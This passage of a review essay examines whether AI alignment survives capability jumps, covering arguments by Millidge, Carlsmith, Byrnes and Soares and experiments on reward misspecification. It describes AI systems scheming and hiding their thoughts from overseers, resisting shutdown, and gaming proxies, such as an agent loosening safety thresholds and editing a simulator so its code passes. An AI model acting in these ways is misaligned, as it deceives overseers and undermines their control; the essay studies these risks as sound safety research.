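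A commenter on Grace's essay raised an objection that is more telling for AI. Surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal, so humans would probably be good at them whatever they valued. An AI that was excellent at surviving would do little to reassure its developers, who want it to keep properties such as honesty and willingness to be shut down, which tend to get in the way of other goals. Cannell's side also answers the point about falling birth rates by saying that groups with few children shrink and others replace them. But that answer relies on selection continuing to correct the error, and a model that gains ability after release may have nothing equivalent acting on its goals.

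### Judging is easier than doing

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a passing conjecture in a paper on training language models from human feedback. In this training, a reward model learns to score outputs roughly as people would, and the language model learns to earn high scores. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the language model it trains. Millidge thinks something similar holds for alignment as a whole, so an AI's ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones may generalize further than its ability to bring them about.

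*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* sums up the argument with the example of an engineered plague. A person can firmly oppose making one without knowing how. Likewise, if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about acts that nobody yet knows how to perform, so the preferences are already there when the AI gains the ability.

Some of Millidge's evidence comes from machine learning, where reward models are often small components attached to a much larger model and work well without much training effort. Consistent with this, Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built judges with as few as 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that rivalled models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) also note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that specially trained judges outperform prompted frontier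 models despite being smaller.

A judge must also work on problems harder than those it learned from, and some evidence suggests that it can. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), researchers trained a reward model on the easier levels of a mathematics problem set and used it effectively to score solutions to the hardest levels. However, mathematics is a favourable case because it has clear right answers.

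Millidge also uses examples from people and from theory to argue that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Young children know what they want, and notice when they don't get it, long before they can get it for themselves. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. A judge that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, whereas an agent trying to achieve something has to handle uncertainty in just the right way.

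The comparison with proofs is the weakest of these. Checking that a program has no security holes can be harder than writing it, and judging whether a plan will turn out well may similarly be harder than making the plan. The plague example has a similar gap, because the person opposes something already labelled "a plague". An AI might instead face a long series of laboratory steps, and working out where they lead takes some of the same skill as planning them. Millidge could reply that an AI's knowledge of values is part of its general model of the world, so a better planner should also be better at recognizing what its plans involve. That reply is fairly good when the same model both plans and judges, but not when a small, fixed judge assesses a much stronger planner.

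Caution helps only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty. In CoinRun, the error affected both the agent's actions and its estimates of reward.

Millidge acknowledges the related danger that a reward model may have flaws that a policy can find by optimizing directly against it. This is especially likely when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, which Millidge calls typical of current systems. The small size of reward models suggests that judging is easy, but it also creates this imbalance.

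### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Most of this evidence concerns what an AI understands, and the pessimists largely agree that a capable AI will understand people well. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle is neural network training's bias toward simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". An AI could understand the goal without being motivated to pursue it, just as people can understand genetic fitness without trying to maximize it. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instill values in an agent that runs partly on planning and partly on trained habits.

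Carlsmith gives the best answer to this, in the eighth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith argues that natural selection couldn't have pointed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, however, learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from a vast amount of human writing before developers begin to shape its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this makes the model more likely to build its motives out of those concepts, but doesn't guarantee it.

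Carlsmith also doubts that training a model to choose well is so different from other machine-learning tasks. Image classifiers recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs, even though they make mistakes no person would make. If developers train a model to choose the options that comply with its instructions, and it isn't trying to mislead them, he sees no obvious reason why it should do much worse on unfamiliar options than a classifier does on unfamiliar photographs. Researchers can test this by training a model on one set of options and checking its choices on another.

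Another difficulty is that a preference may not cover an option that nobody had thought of when they expressed it. Suppose people teach an AI to protect their children, and it later becomes possible to move the children's minds onto silicon chips. The earlier lessons may not settle whether that counts as protection. According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the optimists can answer that an unsure AI can ask people or act conservatively. That is sensible, but the AI has to recognize that the new option raises a new question, and someone has to be available to answer it.

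### Whether alignment methods survive upgrades

Pope thinks two feedback loops could produce very fast progress: AIs doing research on AI, and AIs gathering or refining their own training data. He expects alignment to mostly survive both, for reasons unrelated to evolution.

For research-driven progress, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and doesn't expect any pairing to go catastrophically wrong. For example, a method for training models from human feedback should still work after developers find a better balance between model size and amount of data. Giving a model a way to look things up might disrupt some settings, but ordinary engineering could fix them. Pope makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure. He proposes that anyone can test his view by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether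 the advance makes the technique less effective.

The proposal is useful, but the list is mainly efficiency gains and design changes. It includes less about advances that give a model options it never had before, the kind the pessimists worry about.

Pope considers self-refined training data riskier than changes to architecture, because models get their values much more from data. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and because current alignment methods already handle the enormous variety of text on the internet. He is less sure about the long-term effects of training models on other models' output.

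Later findings, such as emergent misalignment, support that doubt more than the reassurance. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, warns that when a model learns from a misaligned teacher's output, filtering out the visibly bad examples may not remove unwanted traits, which can survive in subtler patterns.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and final training. The choice of documents affected behaviour in tests close to the training material, but made no substantial difference in more realistic tests of chat and of work as an agent. That counts against the idea that good values learned from documents carry over easily to new situations, though the misaligned documents didn't have a lasting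 effect either. OpenAI calls these early negative results and still hopes that other versions will carry over better. The experiment changed the situation and not the model's ability, so it bears on capability jumps only indirectly.

### Goals that are good enough

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith requires an AI's goals to give good results only under the options, constraints and amount of optimization that the AI will actually have. He calls this "an importantly lower bar" than the one in some discussions of alignment, which ask whether a goal would give good results however powerfully an AI pursued it. In principle even a schemer could meet Carlsmith's standard, if people never let it escape.

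The content of a goal also affects how easily it carries over to a more capable system. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible across all of space and time has a use for unlimited power. One told to make between three and five paperclips by 5 p.m. today can achieve more than 99% of its goal without doing anything destructive, at least if it isn't arbitrarily powerful.

This bar rises with capability, so a goal that meets it today may fail once the AI has better options. Carlsmith says that monitoring and security must stay strong relative to the AIs as they improve. His argument doesn't show that a model which passes before a jump will pass afterwards. It does support a more modest aim for developers, to keep an early generation of roughly human-level AIs safe enough to do a great deal of alignment research before anyone builds much stronger ones.

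The later essay, which Carlsmith wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, applies the same idea to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs would have the tangle of alien drives the book describes, but he thinks the book does too little to show that these drives would lead to catastrophe. He accepts that a slightly wrong goal could ruin the future if an AI optimized the long term for it with extreme force. But he argues that developers needn't build such an AI and can instead aim for one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown.

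Carlsmith illustrates the difference with two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. Even if honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty might not stop the second. But the two concepts may also lead to the same behaviour in every unfamiliar case that matters. Two people can disagree about honesty in strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy.

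Carlsmith thinks small errors do less damage with honesty because it works more like a filter than a quantity to maximize. Recognizing a cat in a photograph takes a less exact concept of "cat" than producing the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest person checks that a plan involves no lying and then chooses on other grounds. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that human value is fragile, but no similar argument that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that slightly different decision criteria would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power despite identical behaviour in training.

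Even without such an argument, corrigibility might not be robust, and Carlsmith takes seriously the instrumental pressure against deference that Soares and Yudkowsky describe. He worries that an AI might give honesty too little weight when the stakes are high, or that its concept of lying might stop applying properly once it thinks about the world in new terms.

He is less persuaded by the book's claim that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied, and that this is enough to make it seek more power. The AI would weigh that drive against its aversion to going rogue and its fear of failing. One ambitious drive would be enough only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI. But a large enough capability jump could greatly reduce the downside.

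Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would be smarter and have more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could raise an AI's capability only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more important work. They would then never have to rely on training given to a weaker version. Like Hebbar's objection, this plan suits a newly trained model better than one that improves while in use, which may already have dangerous options.

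Carlsmith thinks that people who treat AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it's easy. He adds that models that misbehaved had mostly done so for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task, and not in pursuit of anything strange. This is stronger evidence against the book's picture of alien drives than against the capability-jump scenario, in which the proxy can be as ordinary as finishing the task.

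Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AIs safe, and he wants early AIs to help find an alternative. He also worries that an AI would get around its scruples, as the smile-making AI got around its programmers' edits. Even an AI that perfectly met human ideals of virtue might, if it had enough ways to take over, find one that violated none of those ideals. His optimism is therefore mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict.

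## The view that it depends on open-ended learning without supervision

People can't easily restrict an AI's options if the AI keeps creating new ones. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn somewhat like brains do, argues that the pessimists and the optimists are partly thinking of different systems. If people take part in nearly every step of an AI's work, they can clarify what they want whenever a discovery raises a new question. An AI that develops whole new fields without them would face situations very different from those in its training, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic about that case.

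### How a system can outgrow its training

Byrnes thinks progress requires generation, selection and accumulation. Scientists come up with ideas, keep the ones that seem true or useful, and build on those. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data.

AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without new data, because a built-in simulator identified which positions were checkmate. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof, can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. Byrnes treats these as special cases. No program can reliably check whether a military strategy or a business plan is right, and people built most of mathematics before proof assistants existed. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment,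 a sense of whether ideas fit together. It works in any field, and it can improve with practice even if nobody checks the answers.

This is Byrnes's main disagreement with Pope, who explained humanity's leap by the rate at which people pass on what they learn. Byrnes says this explanation covers generation and transmission but leaves out selection and accumulation. He also thinks it's a mistake to measure an AI's progress by how much new data it gathers. Data is necessary, he says, but discernment drives and directs the work, which is why some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements.

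Byrnes adds to Yudkowsky's argument a reason to expect an AI to leave familiar conditions. An AI that did all of this alone would keep changing its own situation, because each discovery would give it options it never had in training. Its skills should still work, since the methods of science apply in any orderly universe, but Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that reality doesn't correct bad values the way it corrects false beliefs.

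One commenter replied that capability rises slowly with computing power, so developers should get experience with each generation of models before the next. Byrnes answered that he meant a different kind of improvement, like the one that took humans from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He also doesn't mean AIs designing better AIs, which he compares to early humans breeding cleverer descendants. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he expects people to waste that time.

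### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Natural selection searches blindly over genomes, whereas developers write the learning algorithm and choose the rewards. Byrnes therefore imagines a designer who works more like a developer.

Ev is a demigod who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and a set of innate drives to guide it. She makes injuries hurt so that humans will avoid them, and makes sweet things pleasant, especially to the hungry, so that they will eat sugary food. She tests groups of humans in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. In 2025 she comes back to see how they are doing.

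Ev finds people eating ice cream and exploring imaginary landscapes indoors. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. She never made them want fitness itself. Byrnes notes that if they wanted it, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. This hardly mattered during her tests, when the drives she chose led to much the same behaviour as wanting fitness would have, but it mattered far more once people could remake their surroundings.

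Ice cream is a good example of the capability-jump scenario. People have the same drive as before and satisfy it openly, but they now have better ways to satisfy it than the ones Ev had in mind. Ozempic and astrology are different, because Ozempic changes a drive and astrology is a new interest. The story therefore includes both a fixed proxy that meets new options and goals that change along the way, and developers would need different tests to catch each.

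Cannell and Grace could reply that Ev should be pleased, since humans are numerous and may spread through the galaxy. Byrnes answers that this depends on which goal we give her. If humans replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that resists cancer, she might be delighted or horrified depending on her goal, but she would have built the same ancient humans in either case. He claims only that she would be surprised, and that developers may be surprised too.

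Commenters pointed out that much of Ev's design carried over, since people still avoid pain and injury even though the dangers now include cars. One argued that developers will reinforce "don't kill humans" so strongly in almost every AI that it should last in the same way. The objection is fair, but Ev built the aversion to pain directly into her humans, whereas fitness was only a by-product of their drives. The comparison is reassuring only if developers can make concern for people a drive of its own. If an AI behaves well because that happens to serve some other drive, its restraint is more like fitness and may not carry over.

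Pope's criticism that ancient and modern people come from separate training runs also partly applies to the Ev story, since nobody in it lives for 100,000 years. The analogy works best when it compares the AI to a whole civilization, which keeps learning while its members are born and die.

### Whether developers can do better than Ev

The most obvious difference between Ev and AI developers is that Ev left, while developers can stay and supervise. Byrnes thinks many people are optimistic because this is how they use AI models now. He is happy with the present arrangement but doesn't expect it to last, since people will eventually build AIs that don't need human help. He also thinks plans to have AI do most alignment research are circular. AI tools might make researchers 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require AIs that can discover things on their own, which are the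 AIs the research was supposed to make safe.

Another hope is that the AI's good motives would persist. An obedient AI trying to work out how proteins fold would then apply its inventiveness to proteins, not to new ways of satisfying its own drives. Byrnes asks how anyone would ensure this, but he calls the step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed" and says the answer depends on how the AI acquired its abilities.

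He is more worried that obedience wouldn't be enough. Researchers now study dangerous viruses in ways that he thinks create far more risk than benefit, and governments often pay for it. An AI that did what these people wanted would help them. One that talked them out of it would need good judgement of its own, which it couldn't get by copying their preferences. (This is a problem for the world even if no AI ever turns against its overseers.)

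Finally, developers can examine a model's internal workings, and might use what they find to give it the right goal directly instead of relying on drives that usually lead to the right behaviour. Byrnes endorses such plans only faintly, calling them "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive every change in how the AI understands the world, and we can't learn from human history whether it would, because Ev never tried to install a goal in this way.

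Byrnes also mentions that we could avoid the problem by giving AIs social and moral drives like ours and accepting whatever they come to want, much as people already do when they leave the world to their children.

### Whether research unsettles goals

Nate Soares doubts that good motives would persist. Holden Karnofsky, who had written a series of essays on AI risk, summarizes an exchange with him in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do really useful alignment research would be dangerous by default, while Karnofsky thought this much less likely.

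They discussed an imaginary case that Karnofsky had designed to be relatively safe. In it, developers train a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, then use roughly ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of her should be safe, because Alice wouldn't build a bioweapon.

Soares expects trouble when the research gets hard. Suppose Alice has decoded every neuron in a network and doesn't know what to do next. A model that has learned only her surface habits might decode the first neuron again. To do what she would do, it needs more general habits, such as removing obstacles, keeping its options open and asking what it is trying to achieve. Soares doubts that an AI can ask that question about its research without also asking it about its goals, much as a thoughtful person who reconsiders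 a project may end up wanting something different.

A commenter under Karnofsky's summary describes how this could make a proxy harmful. An AI that finds its task impossible as stated may ask why it wanted to do the task and how else it could get what it wants. Those questions lead it towards loopholes, which are especially likely where its goal differs from the one people intended. The commenter still gives the argument much less weight than Soares does.

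Soares argues that Alice's good behaviour is harder to learn than her resourcefulness because her restraint fits too many explanations. She doesn't murder strangers to fund her research, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because it would be a bad plan. The data therefore never force the model to learn her actual scruples. If the model's way of pursuing power later drifts, its failure to gain power is a signal it can use to correct itself, but it has no such signal when its scruples drift.

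Karnofsky thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective. He also thinks a realistic amount of training might teach it to avoid obviously terrible acts, which is a much lower bar than sharing all human values. One reviewer of the exchange worries that this requires a narrow middle ground, where the AI imitates Alice well enough to be useful but not so well that it reproduces her ability to rethink everything. The reviewer isn't sure this middle ground exists.

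Soares says his confidence comes from imagining many versions of the argument, in which he proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and an opponent points to training that would have prevented it. Nobody else can check these imagined arguments, and Karnofsky says he doesn't trust that Soares has thought the matter through as well as Soares believes.

Karnofsky and Soares discussed evidence that might change their minds. Karnofsky thinks Soares should reconsider if AIs trained by roughly familiar methods become the main contributors to serious alignment papers while showing little sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs often led research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares was less hopeful of getting clear evidence, because he already considers much alignment research hopeless.

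### Whether the transition has begun

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models did not generate, select and accumulate ideas by themselves "to any significant degree". He added that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture.

The remark about conjectures is now out of date. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) notes that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in discrete geometry. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI released ten results, each costing less than $2,000, on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company also published Lean versions of the proofs.

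Byrnes's broader claim holds up better, because Lean is the kind of perfect external judge that he had set aside. When a commenter under his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) mentioned an AI system that seemed to progress in mathematics as humans do, Byrnes replied that it had relied on Lean and that humans had managed without it. But this reply doesn't fully answer the evidence, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it's worth proving. A model that solves problems that had stumped people for a decade presumably has some of the discernment Byrnes describes, at least in mathematics.

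It is harder to say how much of this the models did alone. For Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, an employee who wasn't a mathematician told the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, quotes that account in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) but warns that generic prompts can hide human expertise in choosing problems, training the model and verifying solutions.

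Some evidence also suggested that AI was not yet creating new areas of thought. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) found in May that the systems were mostly reusing techniques from the literature. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics (reported in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). Both comments are several months old, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

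Byrnes's claim holds up best for accumulation. A model can write notes and read them later, but he doubts that notes can replace learning that changes the model itself. He imagines a language model that saw no linear algebra in training and is then given textbooks on the subject and asked to extend the field. Each sentence in the textbooks relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and Byrnes argues that these concepts would be new to the model every time it produced a word. A human student would also be baffled at first, but some weeks of study would change her brain so that the same sentences made sense.

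A commenter objected that a model could write explanations suited to how it reads, and that reinforcement learning could make it better at this. A model might also automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because it already knows so much from training. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The objection matters for safety even if he is right about linear algebra, because an AI might gain dangerous new options long before it could found a new science.

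### What decides which ideas to keep

Byrnes has since become more definite about where open-ended learning leads. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that superintelligent AI will by default be willing to lie, cheat and steal, and won't care whether people live or die. He doesn't say this of today's language models, which he thinks get nearly all their ability from imitating people and pick up some human decency in the process.

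Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks current models couldn't invent new sciences there, as humans did. If some future version could, it would need a way to decide which new ideas to add to its weights, since keeping whatever seemed right would let errors pile up until it produced nonsense. He argues that this standard would amount to an objective for the AI to maximize. Over the centuries, learning guided by the objective would far outweigh what the models had learned from people. Strong optimization would also distort an innocent objective, so that "it's bad to lie" became "it's bad to get caught lying".

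This failure differs from Ev's, because her humans kept most of their drives and hid nothing from her. In the box, a new objective gradually replaces the old motives, and an AI that minds only being caught has a strong reason to hide what it does. Byrnes's later argument is therefore mostly about changed goals and scheming, and his earlier one gives more support to the capability-jump scenario.

Several commenters thought the decency could last. One put the chance above 50% if developers kept training the AI's character while it learned. The commenter argued that people interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold, and that an AI could likewise check each update against its existing character. Byrnes answers that those updates need training data, and that people who work on language models tend not to say where it would come from. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious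 misalignment debate*, published in June 2026, he repeats the complaint but concedes that developers of language models have many safeguards they haven't fully used, such as limiting reinforcement learning or having experts spend hours judging each answer.

Another commenter argued that pretending to be good is hard work and that AIs judging one another would catch the pretenders. Byrnes thinks it's easy to keep two stories straight, as people do when they discuss a television character and then the actor. If developers could read an AI's thoughts and found it scheming, training it to stop might only teach it to hide the thoughts.

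Humans are the best evidence against Byrnes's prediction, since most of them didn't become ruthless as they built civilization. He attributes this to social instincts, which he says learning doesn't erase because they are part of the system that rewards it. He thinks an equivalent for AI "probably exists" and is trying to find it. If he is right about humans, an AI's good character has to help shape what it learns, so training that character in beforehand isn't enough.

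Byrnes has also said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model purely by reinforcement learning, with no human text to imitate, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning no longer resembled any language. Developers could see either result in ordinary training, without first building an AI that can learn alone for centuries.

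## Does pursuing the same proxy harder make the results worse?

The three views differ partly over what happens when a model keeps a slightly wrong goal and gets better at pursuing it. An invented example shows that the results can get better or worse. Suppose an agent always carries out the available plan with the highest proxy score, and each plan also has a true value to the agent's developers.

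| Plan | Proxy score | True value | When the agent can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | In training |
| B | 8 | 9 | In training |
| C | 14 | 12 | Only with greater ability |
| D | 30 | −100 | Only with greater ability |

In training the agent picks A, as its developers would, so they can't tell from its behaviour that it is following a proxy. Later it becomes able to carry out C and D as well, and it picks D. The true value of what it does drops from 10 to −100, although its goal and its way of choosing have not changed.

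If greater ability had added only C, the agent would have picked C and the developers would have gained 2. Greater ability therefore causes harm only if it adds a plan that scores higher on the proxy than all the others and is bad by the true measure. Developers may not be able to foresee such a plan from the agent's record. The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, so if an agent gained C a year before D, its behavior during that year would look like evidence that the proxy gets safer with capability.

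Someone who agrees with Soares will expect a large set of options to contain many plans like D. Someone who agrees with Millidge or Carlsmith can reply that a model that represents human concepts well would detect what is wrong with D and so give it a low score.

### When theory predicts harm

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned components. A transition model predicts which state of the world will follow each action, and a reward model estimates how good that state is. A better transition model normally helps because the agent makes fewer mistakes. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, better predictions can increase goal misgeneralization, since the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. If the agent can't foresee that a harmful plan leads to a state its reward model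 overrates, it won't choose that plan.

This shows only that greater ability can do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, look for conditions under which it always does. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The AI maximizes a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

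Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the AI could lower a missing attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through an even split of 5 each, which gives the best possible total of 20. But it continues until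 revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, so optimizing the proxy helps people at first but eventually leaves them worse off than at the start.

The lowest possible value of an attribute may not be very bad, so the main theorem requires two more conditions. The first is compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility below whatever level one chooses.

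In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first result but doesn't think the theorem explains why proxies fail. In one of his examples, an agent maximizes happiness and ignores beauty. If the world starts with 2 of each, the agent ends with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, a slight improvement on the original total of 4. If the world starts with 3 of each, the same behaviour makes it worse, because the lost beauty outweighs the added happiness. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

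Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. Actual Balance is much easier to accept than compactness. If the missing feature were breathable air, for example, hardly anyone would dispute it. But Neth's result, like the original theorem, concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm would come. Both also deal mainly with proxies that leave something out. A model can instead give the right things the wrong weights, or pursue something that merely correlates with the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the right.

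Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can benefit from an incomplete proxy if they keep replacing it as circumstances change. For this to work, the AI must not waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to react, or hinder them from adjusting its goal. A large capability jump could break the last two conditions at once. Neth adds that choosing the right replacement requires measuring the things people used a proxy to avoid measuring. He suggests the more modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. That would work for the recommendation system, whose results decline gradually, but not for an agent that goes from plan A to plan D in one step.

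### How often the drop occurs

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same pattern geometrically. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. They represent each policy, or way of behaving, as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

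Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training improves both at first. Then the policy reaches a face of the solid that represents all possible policies, and it can only move along that face. Moving along it still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. This risk returns at each new face and is smaller when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

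Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems, but it shows that optimizing a wrong reward harder often does no harm. They also derived a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

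In these experiments the agent optimizes harder, but its possible policies stay the same. A capability jump could also make new policies possible, so a stopping point that was safe for the weaker agent might not be safe for the stronger one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much developers would have to tell a very capable agent to make its goal safe. They consider goals that judge only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Let *r\** be what the developers want and *r̂* the proxy. If the agent is to avoid catastrophe, the information that *r̂* carries about *r\** must satisfy

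I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ *d* / *p*

The term *d* grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome. If *p* is tiny, the developers need a huge list of safe outcomes in case the first ones are impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might have millions or billions of entries.

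In this model, an agent that acts at random is safe because it takes skill to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A sufficiently capable agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. They also prove that even a proxy with very little information about *r\** can lead to better results than having no AI, if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

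How worrying the bound is depends mostly on an assumption about generalization. In the basic version, the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. In a second version, it generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Millidge would presumably reject both, because a model that has learned human values from a vast amount of text can judge outcomes that nobody described to it. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that filters its actions, such as Carlsmith's honest AI, which rejects any plan that involves lying. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective produced by current methods, which seems too strong given these assumptions.

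### The 2022 experiments with stronger agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the classic experiment on this question, which predates today's language-model agents. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents on nine flawed rewards, then scored them on the true ones. The agents acted in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of road traffic, COVID policy, and insulin treatment for diabetes. Some flawed rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a different measure, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right thing over too small an area.

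They varied capability in four ways:

- **Model size:** they changed the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.
- **Training time:** they trained Riverraid agents for different numbers of steps.
- **Precision of action:** they rounded a traffic agent's acceleration more coarsely or more finely.
- **Quality of observation:** they gave the COVID agent more or less testing data about infections.

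In the best-known case, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The aim is to keep commutes short, but the agent is rewarded for high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down. The average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp never arrived. Stopping is a small-scale version of plan D, since only the more capable agents found it and it scored better on the proxy.

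As models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly at a threshold where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions and warn that people can't predict all of them by extrapolating earlier trends. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases they examined, including some where optimizing the proxy did harm.

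The harms varied in seriousness. The larger COVID model imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward only because that reward included a political penalty for acting before the public saw signs of an outbreak, and a health ministry might well have preferred its policy. The larger insulin models lowered the patient's health risk, but their treatment cost more, which counted as a failure for a patient who needed the cheapest treatment.

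For the other four flawed rewards, larger models did no worse. When Pan and colleagues rewarded a Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger models flew better and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still. The effect also depended on how capability was increased. Under another Riverraid reward, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger models did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. Finer control in traffic lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same, and better testing data in the COVID simulation lowered the true reward slightly.

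Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, using a measure where random guessing scores 50%.

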